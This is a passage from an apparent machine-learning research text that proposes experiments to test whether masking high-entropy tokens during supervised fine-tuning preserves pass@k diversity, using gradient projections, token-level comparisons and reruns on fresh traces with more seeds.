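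If the cross-entropy gradients of uncertain tokens cause the loss of variety, masking those tokens without adding penalties should preserve pass@k better than random masking does. If low gold probability causes the loss instead, the matched low-entropy mask should work about as well. Another run would keep cross-entropy on all tokens and apply the penalties only to the high-entropy ones. If this run matched EKSFT, the masking would be unnecessary.

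To test directly whether high-entropy tokens dominate fine-tuning, the researchers would compute each group's gradient at several points in training and project it onto both the full gradient and AdamW's step. They would also compare the trained models token by token, because models with similar test scores may have changed in different ways. If high-entropy tokens dominate, training on them alone should change the model's probabilities much as full SFT does, and should match full SFT more closely than training on the random group does.

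Rerunning the main experiments for one epoch on 24,000 different traces would avoid repeating traces while keeping the number of updates the same. If the problem is that the model memorizes accidental details of the traces, the advantage of masking should shrink. Detecting differences as small as those reported so far would require several random seeds and a few hundred test problems, and the tests should use both greedy decoding and sampling.
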